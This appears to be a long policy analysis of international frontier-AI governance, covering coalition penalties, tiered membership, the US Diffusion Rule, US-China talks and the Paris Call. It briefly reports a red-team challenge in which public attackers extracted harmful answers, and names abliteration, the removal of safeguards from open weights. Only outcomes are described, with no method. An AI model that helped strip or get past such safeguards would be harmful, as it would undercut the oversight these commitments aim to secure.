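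The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, nearly as many as the Montreal Protocol. It attracted them without a comparable fund, probably because most states had no chemical weapons and gave up little by joining. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among those still outside, and Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's presumed nuclear weapons. Losing access to thiodiglycol is a small penalty for a government that believes its survival is at stake, so these states resemble the one in the joining example with a compliance cost of 9.

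Syria also stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for 16 years, joining in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Inspectors supervised the destruction of the stocks it declared, but investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Coercion got Syria to join the treaty but did not make it comply, as Chayes and Chayes would have expected.

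### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

These cases suggest six conditions under which penalties are likely to bring outsiders in.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members control enough of something that outsiders need | CFCs, international banking | Holds for advanced chips if the main producing countries join; depends on the members for AI markets |
| Officials or companies can identify what to restrict | CFCs, listed chemicals | Holds for chips, partly for online services, not for goods made with AI's help |
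| Complying is cheap, or others help to pay | Substitutes and the Multilateral Fund | Plausible for tests and incident reports; does not hold for withholding a profitable model |
| A state knows what it must do to end the penalty | FATF action plans, Montreal's exemption for non-members that complied | Does not hold yet, because no agreed test exists |
| Members will penalise a state that has friends among them | Failed in the FATF's case on Russia | Doubtful |
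| Outsiders cannot easily replace what they lose | CFC producers were mostly inside the treaty | Holds in part, but smuggling and Chinese chips weaken it |

The conditions partly depend on one another. A coalition that includes the chip-producing countries might control enough hardware to pass the tipping point, but only if all of them take part. If South Korea, for example, kept selling advanced memory chips to outsiders, the others would lose sales without applying much pressure. Outsiders may also find other suppliers over time, whereas CFC producers outside the Montreal Protocol were steadily losing customers to substitutes.

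The lack of an agreed test would be easier to fix than most of the other gaps, at least for tasks certifiers can already do, such as checking a laboratory's security. Members could pay for a poorer country's evaluators, as the Multilateral Fund paid for new refrigerator factories. This would cost little by the AI industry's standards, because most countries have no frontier laboratory and would mainly need trained staff and access to other governments' results.

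No fund of that size could compensate a country for giving up its lead in AI. CFCs had close substitutes, but a laboratory ordered to withhold its best model may have nothing comparable to sell. The nearest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a way to remove a model's dangerous knowledge without damaging its other abilities. If developers could do this reliably for biology, they would lose little by following a rule against releasing models that help amateurs make pathogens, and a moderate penalty might be enough to enforce it.

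Until then, a coalition is more likely to deter a refusal to be tested than to deter the release of a disputed model. If the objecting state and its partners offer chips in return for access, the home state may decide that the chips are worth six weeks with outside evaluators. If they demand that it give up the model, it will probably refuse, and some states are too large to coerce in any case. The objecting state would at least learn from the evaluators' findings what to prepare for, and the home state might be persuaded by them to delay the release for its own reasons.

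## Does tiered membership draw states in or divide them?

A coalition that sells chips only to states whose laboratories admit evaluators already has two tiers, and its designers could add more. A state with no laboratory might have lighter duties, or a state still building a competent regulator might get some of the chips. More tiers give more governments a reason to join. They also rank some governments below others, and the lower-ranked ones may look for a group that treats them better.

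### Capability, compliance and alignment

Capability tiers give more duties to states with frontier developers. The home state in the pathogen example would have to open its laboratory to testers, while a country without a laboratory would only have to report incidents. Most governments would therefore take on few duties by joining. But a state close to the threshold has an incentive to understate its capabilities, for instance by underreporting how many chips its companies own.

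Compliance tiers give benefits to states that meet a standard, as when Mexico regained the right to add flights to the United States. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to states with certified AI oversight is another example. Such tiers reward better oversight directly, though a government may improve only what the assessors measure.

Tiers based on geopolitical alignment reward foreign policy. A government can move up a tier by cancelling a contract with a rival state's supplier, and stay there without employing anyone who can test a model.

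Most real arrangements mix these, and even a little political discretion over admission can remove a state's incentive to comply. Suppose a state values access to the upper tier at 5 and the burden of setting up a competent regulator at 3. If meeting the standard guarantees entry, the state gains 2 by complying. If the upper tier can still refuse it for political reasons, and the state puts its chances at 50%, the expected benefit is only 2.5, which is less than the burden. The state would need to be at least 60% confident of admission for the regulator to be worthwhile. Members can therefore remove the incentive by leaving applicants unsure of admission, even if they never reject anyone.

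### The US AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to running a tiered system for AI chips in 2025. A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which divided the world into three groups. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) and PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis from a Polish research institute, describe them:

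| Group | Members | Advanced chips they could import |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and ten EU countries | No limit |
| Middle tier | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland | About 50,000 per country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Adversaries | About 20, including China, Russia and Iran | None |

The limit was generous by the standards of the time. BIS set it at 790 million units of total processing performance, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about six days. Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, a tenth of its allowance, so PISM expected little immediate harm, but it thought the limit would later become too low for Polish companies to build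 leading models.

A middle-tier government could double its country's limit by reaching a security agreement with the United States. A company based there could gain much more by getting certified by BIS, which would let it buy around 320,000 chips that did not count towards the national limit. It had to promise physical and digital security and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, recommends that applicants also reassess their business with arms-embargoed countries.

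These routes worked like compliance tiers, with the larger reward going to companies rather than governments. An agreement between governments brought 50,000 more chips, while one certified company brought more than six times that. Neither route moved the country into the top group. Officially, membership depended on strong export controls and on policies that matched American security and foreign policy interests. PISM found the selection unclear, given that it left out Israel, Switzerland and 17 EU members.

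American cloud companies could also get blanket permission to build in middle-tier countries, as long as they kept no more than 7% of their computing power in any one of them. A company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's own basic allowance. A middle-tier country could host plenty of computing power but still depend on American companies for it.

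### Objections and withdrawal

Middle-tier governments complained at once, mostly about their rank. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* reports that Poland's embassy asked why the country was in the second tier. Two months later, Polish deputy minister Dariusz Standerski said the Biden administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason", according to a Reuters report reposted by Froggyweb. A government that isn't given a reason for its rank cannot know whether to change its export controls, its contracts or its diplomacy.

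The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Goods normally move between Germany and Poland without customs checks, but American law would have treated a chip differently on each side of the border. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

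Nvidia and the software company Oracle argued that the limits would drive most of the world to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials answered that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the harm the rule would have done to relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

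No country moved up a tier in the Diffusion Rule's four months. That period showed that allies resent an unexplained low rank, but not whether governments would have raised their security standards to get more chips. An earlier deal suggests some companies would have. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The deal took months to negotiate, and the Diffusion Rule was meant partly to replace such bargaining with a standard procedure. Distancing itself from China was as much a change of alignment for G42 as an improvement in security.

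### What replaced the rule

BIS promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and released one on 16 November 2026, the rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule formally repealed the three country groups and the certification programme for data centres, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Until then the Diffusion Rule had remained law, although BIS had never enforced it.

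The older country lists remained in place. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the new rule added five more, including Malaysia and Singapore. The hierarchy therefore remains, but it no longer has published quotas or a standard way to earn larger ones.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt from the new licence requirement in those five countries if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence, even if the competitor is equally careful about its customers.

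The five governments know that BIS is worried about diversion, so they could check who uses their data centres. It is less clear how much checking would get them off the list. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can also designate more countries and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The five could use that time to ask BIS to state what they must do to be removed.

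### The nuclear treaty and the suppliers' group

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has two tiers, and no state can move into the upper one. It limits nuclear-weapon status to the five states that tested a weapon before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. South Africa did this, dismantling six bombs before it joined in 1991. Changing the cut-off would require amending the treaty, which needs the approval of a majority of members, including every nuclear-weapon state.

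Nearly every country joined anyway. States in the lower tier received access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise that the five would negotiate on disarmament and, perhaps most importantly, some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. Permanent inequality therefore need not keep states away if those in the lower tier get something they value.

Tiered membership does leave a grievance. Non-nuclear states frustrated with the pace of disarmament negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 to ban nuclear weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. These states have in effect formed their own group, with rules that the nuclear states ignore.

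If an AI treaty gave lasting privileges to states that had a frontier laboratory on a certain date, governments would anticipate that date during the negotiations, and any state close to qualifying would have a strong reason to train a frontier model before it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries that decides by consensus, sets rules for nuclear trade. Its members began meeting in 1975 in response to India's nuclear test. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear-weapon states and to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. India refused because it would have had to open its weapons facilities to inspectors.

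In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group made an exception for India. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept inspections of the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on tests. Under its separation plan, 14 of its 22 power reactors would come under inspection. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted before allowing the decision.

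Supporters could fairly say that the exception would let inspectors see more of India's nuclear industry. But members had written it for India alone. Pakistan wanted the same treatment and had no list of conditions it could meet to get it. China went on to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, which it said were covered by an agreement from before it joined the group. Members had a weaker case for objecting to China supplying its partner because they had already bent the rule for India, the other side's partner.

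The exception let India buy nuclear goods without making it a member of the group. India and Pakistan both applied for membership in 2016, and China objected to admitting states outside the treaty. The group publishes factors that members consider in such cases, including an applicant's export controls and its adherence to the treaty or an equivalent. A state that satisfies most of these factors still needs every member's consent.

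Chip exporters could enforce tiers more tightly than nuclear exporters can. Belfield points out that each product the suppliers' group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips involve one to three companies. This gives the upper tier more power, so it is more important that its members cannot refuse new members at will.

### The medicines council

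Medicine regulators have created membership tiers that countries do move up. In 1990 the regulators and drug industries of the European Community, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Companies had been repeating similar tests for each market, and the founders wanted common technical requirements. For 25 years, regulators elsewhere could observe the work or copy the guidelines but had little formal say in them.

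In October 2015 the founders turned the body into an association under Swiss law and opened full membership to other regulators. An applicant must first take part as an observer. It has to attend at least three of the council's assemblies over two years, appoint experts to at least two working groups, and apply three basic guidelines on how long medicines stay stable, how factories make active ingredients and how researchers run clinical trials. It then has five years to introduce a further set, including common formats for applications and side-effect reports.

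The regulators of Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016. China's joined in 2017 and was elected to the management committee in 2018. The founders kept permanent seats on the committee, so the council still has an upper tier, but a newcomer can do most of what a founder does.

The council admits regulators rather than states, which made it easier to include both mainland China and Taiwan. Mainland China's regulator joined in 2017 and Taiwan's in 2018. This arrangement might be useful for an AI body that wanted to include both China and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

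Only the council, of these three arrangements, offered a dependable way to reach the upper tier. The suppliers' group accommodated one important state, and the nuclear treaty's upper tier is closed. This is partly because medicines are an easier subject. China's adoption of a clinical trial guideline did not threaten American security, and it helped American companies sell drugs there. Founders of an AI coalition would be more reluctant to promise entry in advance if members received chips with military uses.

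They could still copy the order of the steps. A regulator might begin by observing joint tests, lend evaluators to two of them, and introduce incident reporting and security checks before becoming a full member. It would then have a few years to build the harder capabilities, such as testing whether a model helps with pathogens. Governments could offer a vote and shared test results in return, and handle chips separately.

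### Membership of Pax Silica and WAICO

The newest AI groupings divide countries mostly by geopolitical alignment. Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, had 26 signatories by November 2026, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had grown from 29 founding members to 37, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The newspaper warned of a "Silicon Curtain" between the two groups.

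At least one country, Kazakhstan, belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. There may be others, though the two memberships look quite different. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among WAICO's other founders, and Malaysia and Vietnam are now members too. None of these countries belongs to Pax Silica, which includes most of the large Western economies, India, Japan and several Latin American and Gulf states.

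The two sides attract members with benefits that have little to do with safety, and a government can accept both offers without testing any AI models. In June, Pax Silica's head, Jacob Helberg, announced Pax Pass, which offers faster processing for partners that ship AI supplies through Panama, The National reported. President Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

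A state can probably belong legally to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Pax Silica rests on non-binding declarations, so it cannot prevent a participant from joining WAICO. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), so each government keeps its own policies. WAICO's main functions do not require members to give up American partners either.

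Conflicts could still arise later. If WAICO adopted binding principles that clashed with a standard from a Pax Silica working group, Kazakhstan could not veto them and would have to give a year's notice to leave WAICO. Pax Silica may also develop an inner group. Kazakhstan was not among the ten that signed in San Francisco, and those ten might eventually expect one another to stay out of Chinese-led bodies.

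American export law creates a more immediate limit. Whatever groups Kazakhstan belonged to, a Kazakh data centre would need a licence from Washington to use American chips to give a Chinese company more computing power than the November rule allows. Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee chips either, since Singapore, a member, is on the same new licensing list as WAICO members Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia.

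The blocs are also less separate than their membership lists suggest. The Standard reports that days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China on safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, so Pax Silica's members cannot quickly cut themselves off from China. For now these countries are keeping their options open, which would be harder if either side made its benefits conditional on leaving the other.

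### Entry, appeal, votes and exit

The founders of an AI coalition could write a few rules at the start that would largely determine whether it ends up like the medicines council or the suppliers' group.

They would need to publish entry criteria that an applicant can check for itself. An applicant can check whether it has "a regulator that has repeated two safety evaluations under observation within the past year", but not whether it has "policies consistent with members' security interests". Members will insist on keeping some discretion over military technology, and they could limit the damage by listing in advance which benefits that discretion covers. In the earlier arithmetic, a state certain of getting benefits worth 3.5 would pay 3 for a regulator, even with no hope of the remaining 1.5.

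An appeal matters most for a state that members want to demote. If the coalition demoted the home state because its regulator approved the pathogen model, the home state could demand written reasons within 30 days and ask evaluators from countries not involved in the dispute to repeat the contested test. Their finding would stand unless every member voted to reject it. Poland had no comparable procedure in January 2025, so its ministers lobbied the next administration.

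States in a lower tier also need a vote on the criteria, or the upper tier can raise them whenever newcomers get close to meeting them. Members of the Montreal Protocol solved a similar problem in 1990 by requiring two-thirds of those voting to approve tighter limits on a chemical, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. In a coalition with ten states in the upper tier and thirty in the lower, this rule would require 27 votes if everyone took part, with at least 6 from the upper tier and 16 from the lower. Neither the laboratories' home states in the upper tier nor the states in the lower tier could then change the criteria without persuading most of the other group.

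The rule on exit is the hardest of these to get right. Finke studies an agreement among NATO members and China to cap the computing power used in training, and recommends that a member be able to leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a state outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members would have time to respond before it finished building a data centre. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

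A four-month notice period for withdrawal would suit a member worried about an outsider, but also one planning to break the rules. A state could give notice when its laboratory began a training run and be free of its duties by the time the model was ready. WAICO and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues both require a year's notice. A coalition could keep the shorter period but stop delivering chips on the day of the notice, so that a departing state would lose benefits while still bound by the rules. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because states have used such clauses in disputed ways. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid.

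Members may also want to leave because they no longer see a need for the limits. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies what achievement would end the whole treaty. For AI, he proposes that the cap apply for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and would then need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

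This avoids asking governments to define "safe enough" before anyone knows how, but it gives each member a veto over the next phase. A leading state might reject every proposed condition because the cap suits it. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of members could be enough. In a tiered coalition, that subset would have to include lower-tier states. Otherwise, the states that benefit from the limits would decide when to lift them.

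The conditions would also need to include a way to reverse a mistake. One possible condition is that a capable model must withstand attacks by paid testers for a fixed time. In an exercise that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If members had raised the cap after the first result, they would have needed a rule for lowering it again after the second.

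## Can standards work without the United States and China?

The agreement Finke studied would include China and the NATO countries, so it would cover nearly every laboratory that can train a frontier model. The safety statements that governments have signed cover far fewer. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Call for Control in September 2026 or a similar declaration in Paris that November.

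### How much of frontier AI the two countries have

Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, China about 15% and all other countries about 10%. These shares are rough, because the sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and other countries have built large data centres since.

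China trails the United States by less in model capabilities than in computing power. Epoch calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models remain months behind on general benchmarks.

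This lead affects which standards the American government will accept. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. A six-week wait for an evaluation would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead if it applied only to American laboratories, but none of it if Chinese laboratories had to wait too. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and American policy implied that a bigger lead was always better. A government that thinks this way will probably refuse any standard that slows its own companies unless it also slows China's.

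### What happens when great powers agree or differ

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that the governments with the largest domestic markets decide whether global rules work, because companies need access to those markets. Every government would rather keep its own rules than bear the cost of changing them, so the result depends on whether the great powers want similar rules and whether other governments want roughly what the great powers want.

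| | Other governments want similar rules | Other governments want different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonised standards | Club standards |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards | Sham standards |

The internet's technical protocols are an example of harmonised standards, because almost everyone gains from using the same ones. The great powers write club standards in a small body and press others to follow them, as they did with money laundering. The United States and the EU had rival standards on genetically modified food, and each tried to win other countries over to its own. Sham standards are agreements that governments sign but nobody intends to enforce.

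Different issues in frontier AI belong in different cells of this table. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants amateurs to make pathogens, so a common test for that danger is possible, though poorer countries might resent any conditions attached to it. The two governments differ more over openly released models, on which China has built much of its AI diplomacy, so rival standards are more likely there, and Pax Silica and WAICO could each host one. A rule on military AI could easily become a sham, since both governments can endorse human control without letting anyone verify it.

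Drezner measured power by market size, and in 2007 he thought only the United States and the EU qualified as great powers. The EU's market is still large enough for it to demand answers from American and Chinese laboratories. But its companies do not lead in frontier AI, so the EU can keep a dangerous model off its own market but cannot stop anyone from building it. Drezner's theory also takes governments' preferences as given, and on AI these can change within weeks.

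### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). Former American officials thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

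The first written commitments followed Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 25 and 26 September, the White House and China's State Council published nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The governments issued them separately and did not sign a formal agreement on AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

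What officials said in November went much further than the September texts:

| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written, September | Written, September |
| Incident channel | Written, September | Written, September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Xi's general call for coordination on AI security risks |
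| A human role in major military operations | Bessent's television interview, 20 November | Xi's general call to keep AI under human control |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters, 20 November | Absent from the state news agency's account |

Bessent said in his speech that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the items in the table, this exchange would be the most useful for a common standard, but he presented it only as an expectation.

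Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), mentions a planned "action plan", but for the relationship as a whole.

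Bessent told CNBC that both presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found nothing about this in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

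Even the written commitments lack important details. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On 1 December, the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China, but the military memorandum from September was still unfinished, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

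Trump has rejected any wider agreement. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". He repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, on the trip that produced the joint guardrails. Opposing global regulation is compatible with agreeing to those guardrails if he objects mainly to other countries having a say. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). This could lead to what Drezner calls a club, with the United States and China as its only members.

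### The Paris Call

Other governments have gone ahead without the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to launch the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on.

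Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris declaration, although Bessent joined the discussion. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports that the French presidency first announced six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a tenth, Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not sign.

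Two of the leading American laboratories therefore accepted the text although their government did not. Their commitments cover three main areas:

- **Evaluation.** Signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate".
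- **Incident warning.** Governments and companies will try to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious cyberattacks, loss of control and early signs of serious harm.
- **Shutdown.** Developers will build mechanisms to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use.

The last commitment would apply to accidents like OpenAI's in July. The evaluation commitment has to be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so OpenAI could keep its current limits on what outside assessors see and publish. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this requires little of a company whose government has set none.

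CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on acceptable risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the presidency's announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa did not object to the text but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about the harder promises. A public repository could still be useful without penalties, because anyone could see which signatories had put nothing in it.

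The text also leaves governments free to diverge. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. dpa-AFX noted that no official EU representative was on the list of participants, even though the EU has the strongest powers over frontier models of any authority in Europe.

### What other governments can withhold or offer

The nine governments that signed in Paris represented roughly 14% of the world economy in 2024. With the rest of the EU, their share would be about 27%, close to that of the United States. A joint decision to close a market of that size would worry any American laboratory with customers there, but it would be much less of a worry for a Chinese developer that earned most of its money at home and gave its models away abroad.

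Some smaller economies control technology that both the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment, South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory, and Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips.

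These governments would struggle to use that power to enforce a safety standard of their own. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China since 2019, so it cannot threaten China with losing them. It could offer to resume sales in return for inspections, but the machines contain American technology, and Washington could block the deal. The Dutch could put pressure on the United States by threatening to stop supplying the factories that make chips for American laboratories. But ASML would lose some of its best customers, and the Netherlands, like Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, relies on American military protection. Refusing to service machines would also take time to affect AI training.

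Countries can also exert influence more gently, by offering expertise. At the Paris meeting, Britain and Japan both offered help from their government AI institutes. A laboratory may welcome evaluators who find a weakness before criminals do, and a small country can adopt their results without building its own institute. But the American government can cut off foreign evaluators' access to American models. Under its June order against Anthropic, a British evaluator would have needed an American licence to use the models covered by the order.

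Governments could reduce this dependence by building a frontier model together. In November 2025, the Paris Peace Forum (2025) published a plan by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and several research institutes for countries to pool computing power, data and talent. By Epoch's rough figures, countries other than the United States and China together had about two-thirds as much computing power as China, and American companies owned part of that share. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, other governments would have fewer data centres to inspect and more reason to pay for their own. A joint laboratory would give them bargaining power, but it would also add a competitor to the race they want to make safer.

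### Which agreement should come first

The United States and China could agree on a minimum standard first and then open it to everyone else, or a wider group could adopt a standard that the two powers accept later.

Suppose that, on the scale from the earlier bargaining example, the United States prefers level 2, China prefers 3 and the other governments prefer 7. If no standard existed yet, the two powers could agree on anything up to 4, and the others would join because they would prefer 4 to no standard. If the others adopted level 7 first, the United States would be 5 points from its preference inside the agreement and only 2 points from it with no standard. It would join only if staying out left it another 3 points worse off. At level 5, a penalty of 1 point would be enough. A wider group can therefore write a stricter text, but it needs more leverage to bring in the two powers.

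The best precedent for starting with the United States and China is their agreement on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced many ozone-damaging chemicals but warm the climate. Several governments had proposed since 2009 that members of the Montreal Protocol limit HFCs, and China was among those that resisted. In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work together on reducing them. In October 2016, nearly 200 members adopted limits in Kigali, with later deadlines for developing countries. The bilateral deal was only part of the cause, since substitutes existed and India also had to be persuaded, but it removed one of the largest obstacles.

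A minimum AI standard agreed by the United States and China would probably begin with things that each side can check without entering the other's laboratories, and these may not be the most dangerous. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain similarly exempted underground tests from their ban on nuclear testing because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 100 countries signed it within months. France and China refused to join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

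An agreement between the two countries could also be fragile. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Other governments should worry about an agreement that depends on two men staying in office. A wider treaty would give those governments a say and might survive a change of president.

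Accounting partly supports the second order. The EU required listed companies to use international accounting standards from 2005. China adopted similar standards in 2006, and in 2007 the American regulator let foreign companies use the international standards when raising money in the United States. American companies still use American rules. China also joined the medicines council long after others had written its main guidelines. In both cases, companies gained from having fewer sets of rules, and no government gave up a military or technological advantage.

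The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines required governments to give up something of military value. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Even so, American policy moved towards the treaty's rules for years. But the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. A strict standard can influence powerful outsiders for a time, but members may abandon it when a rival that never accepted it becomes more threatening.

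These cases suggest starting with the two powers on anything that would make them hold back a valuable model, and with a wider group on testing methods and incident categories, which countries can adopt with little sacrifice. The two efforts could also help each other now. Washington and Beijing have a warning channel but no published threshold for using it, while the Paris signatories have promised to work on common incident categories. If the signatories finish first, the two powers could use their categories without joining anything. Britain wants AI to be prominent in 2027, when it chairs the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU.

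### Openly released models

Openly released models weaken both approaches. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes copies that others have downloaded. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by altering its weights, a technique called abliteration. The signatories acknowledge this risk and the benefits of open models, but do not say when a developer should keep a model closed.

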